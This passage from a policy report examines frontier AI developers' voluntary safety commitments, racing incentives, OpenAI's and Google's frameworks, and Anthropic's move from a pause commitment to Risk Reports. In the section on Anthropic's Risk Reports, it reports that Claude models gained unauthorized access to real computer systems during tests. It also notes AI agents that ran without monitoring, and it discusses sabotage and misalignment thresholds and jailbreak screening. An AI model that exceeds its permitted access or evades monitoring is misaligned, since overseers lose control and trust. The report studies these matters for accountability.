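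Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Fudenberg and Koh model the disclosure of safeguards, which has different effects. A company can report that it has protected its model against theft without revealing how close it is to overtaking anyone, which avoids most of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The report can also reassure a rival that it won't be the only one being careful. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay if its competitors are being more careful, but it can hardly get evidence of that if they keep their safeguards secret. Disclosure may also have the opposite effect, since a company that learns its rival's protections are poor has less reason to wait until its own are in place.

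Publishing research methods is a different case. Gan argues that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Commitments that companies choose to make

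The two developers in the table could solve their problem by contract. Each promises to forfeit 6 if it proceeds, and the contract takes effect only if both sign. Once it is in force, each does better by holding. Each also has a reason to sign, because it gets 0 with the contract and −10 without it.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied a similar arrangement in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They simulated a population whose members copy whichever strategies do well. Teams race in pairs. A careless team works faster and saves the cost of precautions, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Before the race, the two teams may commit to working safely. If one breaks that commitment, the other team or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A team that never commits can take risks without being punished.

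When carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the teams are collectively better off taking the risk if the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, they work safely without any rule. Between those figures, they would all be better off working safely, but their incentives favour carelessness. Han and colleagues found that punishing all careless teams could suppress risks worth taking when the chance of disaster was below 33%. Voluntary commitments avoided this and, between 33% and 78%, generally produced more safety than punishment alone.

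Voluntary commitments work in the model because a successful strategy is to be safe with teams that commit and careless with teams that don't. A team that refuses to commit therefore can't take advantage of a careful partner. But the commitments need an effective penalty, because when punishing a cheat hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams commit and then break their promise.

The finding that some risks are worth taking is harder to apply to frontier AI because, in Han and colleagues' model, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, not its rival or the public. If a disaster also harmed other people, fewer risks would be worth taking, and it would be much harder to defend exempting a company because it had openly refused to commit.

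### A rival that no rule reaches

A contract or law may not cover an important competitor, such as one in another country. Suppose a rule covers only one of two developers, and the other will proceed regardless. If both proceed, the total risk is 10 points. If the covered developer holds back, the risk falls to 5 points, provided its rival behaves as before. Holding back increases the total risk only if the rival, once in the lead, creates more than 10 points of risk alone.

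The covered developer still does worse by holding, because it gets −13 instead of −10. The rule hurts that developer even though it halves the chance of a catastrophe, so a company's own loss from restraint doesn't show that restraint would be bad for everyone.

More generally, holding back does harm when it increases the risk from a rival by more than the risk it removes. If a careful developer would add only 1 point of risk, not 5, holding back would make things worse if the risk from the rival rose by more than 1 point. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for a developer that really is much safer than its competitors.

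A rival might become more dangerous once it was in front if it had relied on the careful developer's safety research, or if the extra customers paid for faster development. But it would also be under less competitive pressure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, so a competitor that drops back makes the leader safer.

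Gan's models provide evidence both for and against one developer slowing down alone. When one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%, and risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves, but still large. However, Gan assumes that all three companies are equally dangerous at a given pace, which leaves out the careless rival that Anthropic worries about. Whether the others slow down at all also depends on how much the market is worth to them.

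*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a careless rival in its account of two countries. The country that is behind learns about safety half as fast as the leader and copies much of its progress from it. If the leader accepts a ceiling on monthly risk while the follower races, the leader becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the risk of one worldwide rises. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the race, when the models are most powerful and the follower can catch up.

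So unilateral restraint can backfire on these assumptions, but the timing matters. In the same model, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops completely, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. A three-month pause early on would leave the leader in front. The company in the opening case has less room to pause because its rival is so close. To argue that waiting would make the world less safe, the company would have to estimate how much more dangerous the rival would become and show that this increase exceeds the risk of releasing its own model without the protections.

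## How voluntary safety commitments work and how well they have been kept

In Han and colleagues' simulations, voluntary commitments worked because teams that broke them were penalized. Frontier developers have been making such commitments since 2023, mostly without agreeing on any penalty. A company that breaks one risks little except its reputation, and only if outsiders can tell. Whether they can tell depends largely on how precisely the company worded the commitment.

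### The steps of a safety framework

Most safety frameworks follow the same sequence. The cybersecurity rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, are a good example:

1. OpenAI names a threat. Here it is that a single attacker with a powerful model could hack military or industrial systems.
2. It sets a capability threshold. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.
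3. It tests the model. Automated tests come first, each with a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a warning sign. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Experts can investigate further if the results are unclear.
4. It applies safeguards. OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each one to a safeguard, and measures how well the safeguard works.
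5. It stops if the safeguards are missing. OpenAI may not release a High model without them, and must halt further development of a Critical one.

### Who makes each decision

OpenAI controls all of these steps. It tracks a threat only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics without thresholds. It gave reasons for both changes, such as that nuclear weapons require classified knowledge and scarce material. These reasons may be good, but OpenAI did not need outside approval to make the changes.

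OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's senior staff, makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. It uses test scores as evidence, but they don't settle the question. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject their advice or decide without them. The board is the main check on the leadership and can reverse its decisions.

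OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the website AI Lab Watch, calls the revision clearly better than the previous version, but objects that OpenAI mostly doesn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work, which makes the framework less of a commitment.

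OpenAI's rules require it to halt development of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule would let OpenAI resume development once it has written down those safeguards. A separate rule requires enough protection during development, but OpenAI decides how much is enough.

Finally, OpenAI's leadership can amend the document on the advisory group's recommendation. In April 2025, Fortune reported that the company had removed its promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised its clearer risk categories. The change may matter less than it seems, because both the old rule and the new one allow release once safeguards have reduced the risk far enough.

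OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it rated Astra under version 2, according to *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), an article on the PyTorch Korea forum. Help Net Security reported that the security requirements behind OpenAI's partial pause included isolated testing environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so the precautions went beyond paperwork. Whether a partial pause satisfied the promise to halt depends on whether those requirements met a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself judged.

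### What companies promised governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and build AI that helps with major social problems. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. None of the commitments required a company to hold back a dangerous model.

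Sixteen companies went further in May 2024, when they accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to continue with a model only if it judged the remaining risk would stay below them. If no safeguard could achieve that, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and each company would write its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate".

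The companies also wrote that their approaches "may evolve" with the science, and promised to explain any changes publicly. This allowance covers the approaches in all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to deploy. On a generous reading, a company may drop that promise as long as it publishes its reasons, so it must disclose changes to its rules but need not keep them. On a stricter reading, it may change only how it achieves the agreed outcomes. But the relevant outcome is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", which still gives them a lot of discretion. Anthropic, which had signed in Seoul, published its reasons when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026.

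The easiest Seoul promise to check was that each company would publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear on METR's list of published frameworks from December 2025. The six missing are IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of these six were not training models near the frontier, so their absence matters less than OpenAI's or Google's would.

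### Stopping conditions in four frameworks

The table compares when four large developers must hold back and how much discretion they keep. The Google entry comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. The Meta and xAI entries describe the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025.

| Developer | When it must hold back | Room it leaves itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No release at High and no further development at Critical without sufficient safeguards | May lower its safeguards after a rival's less protected release, on conditions |
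| Google DeepMind | No external release until internal reviewers accept the remaining risk; adequate security needed for further development | Counts rivals' weaker safeguards when judging its own risk |
| Meta | Stops development at its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk | Threshold depends on what the model "uniquely" enables |
| xAI | Has conditions for halting release but not development | Describes procedures it "may utilize" |

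OpenAI's escape clause is narrower than Google's because OpenAI must announce any relaxation and stay more protective than the rival. Google counts marginal risk in its ordinary assessment and can treat its security as adequate if it matches that of comparable models. OpenAI's advisory group also weighs the risk from other companies' models, so a rival's release can affect the group's judgement even if OpenAI never uses the escape clause.

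The argument for Google's approach is sensible. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards at Google protect few people, and Google writes that its security recommendations work only if the whole field adopts them. But one careless newcomer could give every other developer a reason to weaken its safeguards to match. OpenAI's clause would keep OpenAI's safeguards slightly above the newcomer's, which is only a small improvement if the newcomer's are very poor.

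Meta's use of "uniquely" could have a similar effect without mentioning rivals. If another company's model already makes an attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable that attack and so hasn't crossed the threshold.

The company in the opening case would have more freedom under Google's rules than under OpenAI's. For misuse risks such as hacking, Google requires safeguards other than security only before external release, so with adequate security the company could keep developing the model and let its staff use it. Its reviewers could also take a rival's poorly protected model into account once that model was public. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the newsletter Frontier Risk, considers the latest version an improvement overall but finds its new governance section thin. That section is one paragraph long and doesn't name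 the body that approves a release.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores predate Anthropic's 2026 revision of its framework and version 3.1 of Google's.

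The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since those older industries learned from decades of accidents. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps weren't due to missing science. The largest gap was in governance, where the median company scored 20% but copying the best practices would have earned 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. In risk analysis, even copying the best practices would have earned only 39%, which suggests nobody yet knows how to do it well.

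Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, although the Seoul signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell when a model breaches a threshold. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

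### Whether companies kept their promises

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents, and they caution that the companies' conduct may differ. A company with a vague framework may score badly without breaking a promise, because it promised so little, while a company with a detailed framework is easier to catch breaking one. Critics who look only at broken promises therefore reward companies for promising less.

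*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on how well their publicly disclosed behaviour matched the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. The scores counted only what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private, so some of those eleven may have protected their models well without the public being able to tell.

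The *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on both their promises and their conduct. Its July 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas, and the highest grade was a C+. A combined grade is useful for comparing companies, but readers can't tell from it whether a company with a low grade broke its promises or made weak ones.

Some promises are easier to check. At the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The British government said the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments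 were enough.

Several safety reports have also been late or missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the March release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that none was coming because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later.

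Google's and OpenAI's replies both relied on definitions. The White House commitments called for reports on significant public releases of the most powerful models, so a company could avoid reporting by describing a release as experimental or a model as below the frontier. Either description may be fair, but millions of people can use an "experimental" model, and they face its risks whether or not the company considers it finished.

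Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in 2026 was more cautious. On September 30, it gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. On October 13, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's precautions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also from October, after the first outside use. This was not clearly a breach, because Google's framework allows low-risk releases to a small number of trusted testers without a full capability assessment if internal reviewers accept the risk.

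The report is 217 pages long. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the detail but was frustrated that he often couldn't tell what the scores meant, and that Google sometimes changed which older model it compared against, always to the new model's advantage. Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of its thresholds. A company can thus keep its promise to publish and still leave a well-informed reader unsure how dangerous its model is.

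### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The most recent joint pledges place more emphasis on oversight and less on withholding dangerous models. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They committed to these steps whether or not the law required them, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The outside audit could make companies less reliant on judging their own compliance. But the accord includes no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. It also does not repeat the Seoul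 promise to withhold a model whose risks are intolerable.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, 2026. Developers agreed to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, create ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also plan to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats in one public repository. This would make it much easier for outsiders to compare companies and notice when one has published nothing.

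Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, along with companies and civil society groups, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not listed as signatories. The US Treasury secretary attended, but the United States did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

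The French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions for the pledge, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Other signatories may criticize a company that breaks the pledge, but they have agreed on no procedure for deciding whether a company has broken it. Google and Meta have not signed, which also limits how much the pledge can reassure a developer that its competitors will be careful.

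Britain hopes to bring more countries into an agreement when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), an announcement from Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office, sets out his proposal for a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact is still a proposal, with no signatories and no agreed consequences for a breach.

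## Anthropic's move from a pause commitment to published risk reports

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that promise with a commitment to publish regular Risk Reports.

### The pause commitment and its escape clause

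In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was going to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models," as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*.

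The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened it. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and work hard to persuade the US government to act.

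Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Suppose the model in the opening case could also automate AI research, so that the strictest parts of both versions applied. Under the 2024 text, the company would have to hold back until it had reason to think the rival's safeguards were inadequate, whereas version 3.0 would let it go ahead until it had strong evidence that they were good.

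### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarizes both.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
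| Help expert teams make new types of such weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and recommend ways to detect the threat early | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage an organization that relies on it | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the model won't commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
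| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test the model's goals | Make a strong argument that nobody, including states and the developer's own chief executive, can misuse the model catastrophically, and that it has no dangerous goals |

The recommendations include the hardest requirements, such as security strong enough to stop a state-level attacker from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had previously planned to require that security of itself, but it now says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own. Hacking isn't in the table because Anthropic has no threshold for it, so the model in the opening case would trigger none of these plans unless it also had one of the abilities listed there.

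Anthropic has several duties that apply whatever its competitors do. It must keep its ASL-3 protections, including programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model used only by its staff poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. Anthropic must let employees report breaches of the policy anonymously, and may not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. About once a year, it must pay an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures.

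These duties are unconditional only in that they don't depend on rivals. Anthropic's board can change any of them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided that the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet one of these duties.

Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but its goals aren't binding. Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken goals just because it failed to reach them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, the original goals included publishing a plan for policymakers by July 2026, having a world-class internal team attacking Anthropic's own safeguards by January 2027, and improving security in many areas by July 2027. Anthropic expected that AI might automate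 research as early as the start of 2027, so a missed deadline could leave it with very powerful models and unfinished protections.

By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals, according to its log of policy changes (2026). It had launched its most ambitious security research projects and written an internal report on how changing the way it retains data could improve its safeguards. Both goals were first steps, so meeting them shows little about whether the projects will succeed.

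### Revisions from April to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Much of the work went into defining when AI has automated AI research. The definition matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models that can automate that research.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic had a lower threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had controlled the risk. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that it was relying on more subjective judgements than it would like. It removed the threshold two weeks later.

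The replacement threshold in version 3.0 was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that "progress" meant gains in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. The July version gives two tests. A model meets the first if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

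Under the second test, Anthropic says it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it enough to keep the overall pace of progress level. It argues that such a trend may continue without accelerating, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That aim is reasonable, but a company could depend heavily on AI for its research progress and still not have to delay or get the outside review that the policy requires for some reports on models past the threshold.

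Other changes affected who sees the risk assessments. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review. In July Anthropic required itself to disclose each redaction in a public report, but stopped promising the full text to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now receive the full report, and the others get a version with minimal redactions.

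### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led development of version 3.0. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, but came to think that the early policy required some of the wrong things.

Karnofsky's argument starts with requirements that Anthropic couldn't meet. People at the company generally understood the next safety level, ASL-4, to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. The requirement therefore did little to help them decide what to do next.

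The requirement also discouraged candour, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, which Karnofsky thought would bring the public little benefit. He felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic reached unreasonable conclusions, but he expected the pressure to grow as models improved.

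A developer may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused under such uncertainty would struggle to convince others that the pause was necessary.

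Karnofsky doubts that other companies would follow if Anthropic slowed down alone. He thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and hire. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future situation, but he has little confidence that anyone can describe that situation well enough in advance to make a binding promise about it.

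The first two steps are good reasons to drop a requirement that a company can't meet and has an incentive to avoid triggering, but not to drop every pause commitment. Anthropic could have kept a smaller one with a condition it could meet, such as a promise not to release a model until outside testers had tried and failed to break its safeguards.

The grey zone is a problem for disclosure too. If the evidence is too weak to persuade governments when a company pauses, a report based on the same evidence may not persuade them either. A pause at least shows that the company is willing to give something up for its beliefs. Williams and Freund similarly write that pausing would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious.

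The claim about rivals is harder to assess. Gan's model of three companies gave the opposite result, because the other two slowed down when one nearly stopped. Karnofsky knows things about the companies that a simple model leaves out, but he also works for one of them.

### Public goals without a threat to stop

Karnofsky thinks a public goal can change a company's behaviour without a threat to stop training. Once leaders have endorsed the goal, employees who put it at risk meet resistance, and colleagues can take the dispute to senior managers. Missing the goal embarrasses the company and can affect performance reviews.

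Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic wanted to stop people from using them to get help with chemical and biological weapons. It had to build screening programs into its products and keep them cheap to run. It had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the programs blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering its models ran the same checks. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very similar to the policy, though he isn't sure the result justified the effort.

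However, Anthropic did this work under the old policy, when missing the target could have forced it to pause. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from the public goal, but one success isn't enough to tell whether the goal or the threat of a pause mattered more. The harder goals in the Roadmap will be a better test, because Anthropic risks little more than embarrassment if it misses them.

He also describes a more modest effect. Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. When employees later considered changing those safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Publication can therefore discourage small increases in risk, even if it rarely stops a release.

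### Objections and replies

Many people understood the old promise as firm. Mowshowitz recounts that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed revisions, and Hubinger says he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

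That reply is correct about the text but doesn't fully answer the complaint, because people judged Anthropic and decided whether to work there partly on the impression the company gave. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the promise look far more ironclad, and that this showed poor judgement. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants the company held to account. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the promise, but he now describes the company as "intending" to carry out its new duties and refuses to call them commitments. This loss of trust matters because a policy built on disclosure depends on readers believing what the company discloses.

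A second complaint is that a report of high risk won't stop a release. Mowshowitz points out that version 3.0 sets no condition that a model must meet before release, and that Anthropic judges the strength of its own safety argument. Karnofsky sees an advantage in this, because report authors can be more honest when a bad conclusion has no automatic consequences. Williams and Freund worry about the loss of the pause commitment but think it matters less than it seems to, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also note that a company that retained the commitment and then relied on the escape clause would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.

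Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, raised a related concern that without a fixed point at which development stops, danger may rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Honest reporting doesn't solve this if each report shows only slightly more danger than the one before.

Many other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Karnofsky replies that these policies would not have made any frontier company pause for long, so little is lost if companies admit it. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and push the worst to improve. OpenAI still acted on a stopping rule after Anthropic's change, with its partial pause on Astra, but it was rewriting its framework at the time, so its example may not last.

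Finally, if no company can safely stop alone, as Anthropic argues, then it should be pressing for a law that makes all of them stop. Williams and Freund think its efforts fall short of this. Mowshowitz goes further and says its leaders share responsibility for the lack of political support they cite, because they have rarely explained the danger with enough urgency. Karnofsky answers that he is disappointed by how little interest there is in strong regulation, but that Anthropic has to plan for the politics it faces.

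Anthropic has since moved some way towards its critics. In its proposals for legislation, it says that transparency alone is "not sufficient for advanced AI", although it also wants developers to publish risk reports at least every six months. Under its own policy, if Anthropic ever justifies going ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, and the risk across the industry is high, it must report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

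### What the first two Risk Reports said

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risks from sabotage and known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new types of weapons "low", but with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. METR (2026) agreed with the sabotage rating for Claude Opus 4.6 but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

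The ratings then worsened in small steps. In a later assessment, Anthropic called the risk from misaligned models (those that act on goals their developers did not intend) "very low" but higher than before. When it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the risk "low" in the summary of the accompanying document and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25. Seven weeks later, in the August Risk Report, it raised the rating to "low". Painter had worried about this kind of gradual change, and the mix-up in June suggests readers could easily miss it.

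Anthropic gave recent security incidents as a reason for the August increase, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in an outside party's setup connected the models to the internet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic noticed these cases only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests. Mowshowitz therefore doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice if a model misbehaved more seriously.

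The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's main unconditional safeguard, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers. Anthropic worsened its rating for known types of weapons as a result. A duty to maintain a safeguard is worth less if the company can fail to notice a gap in it for most of a year. But outsiders might never have learned of this gap without the report.

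Anthropic also revealed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased system, "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

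Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but wrote in August that he had been wrong. He thought Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. His change of mind supports Karnofsky's prediction that companies report more honestly when a bad result doesn't force them to stop. But this is one reader's judgement, and he can't know what Anthropic left out.

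### Whether the reports changed any decision

Neither report led Anthropic to slow down at the time. In February the company judged that it should continue. In August, according to Axios, it was not slowing development broadly, even though it had raised its estimate of the risk. It had no plans to release Model 2, but it did not present this as a response to danger, telling Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

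On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited its decision to drop the pause commitment. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The statement shows that dropping the commitment was still hurting Anthropic's reputation nine months later, even though the company had published two Risk Reports.

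Six days later, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, though some thought the problem was fixable. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

Anthropic did slow down that month, but no rule in version 3.4 required it to do so just because its risk ratings had risen. The August report may have contributed by putting the worsening risks on record, but employees and outside critics were also pressing the company, so it is hard to know how much the report mattered. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay to its next training run may be too short to meet that condition.

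## What the disclosure laws of California and New York require

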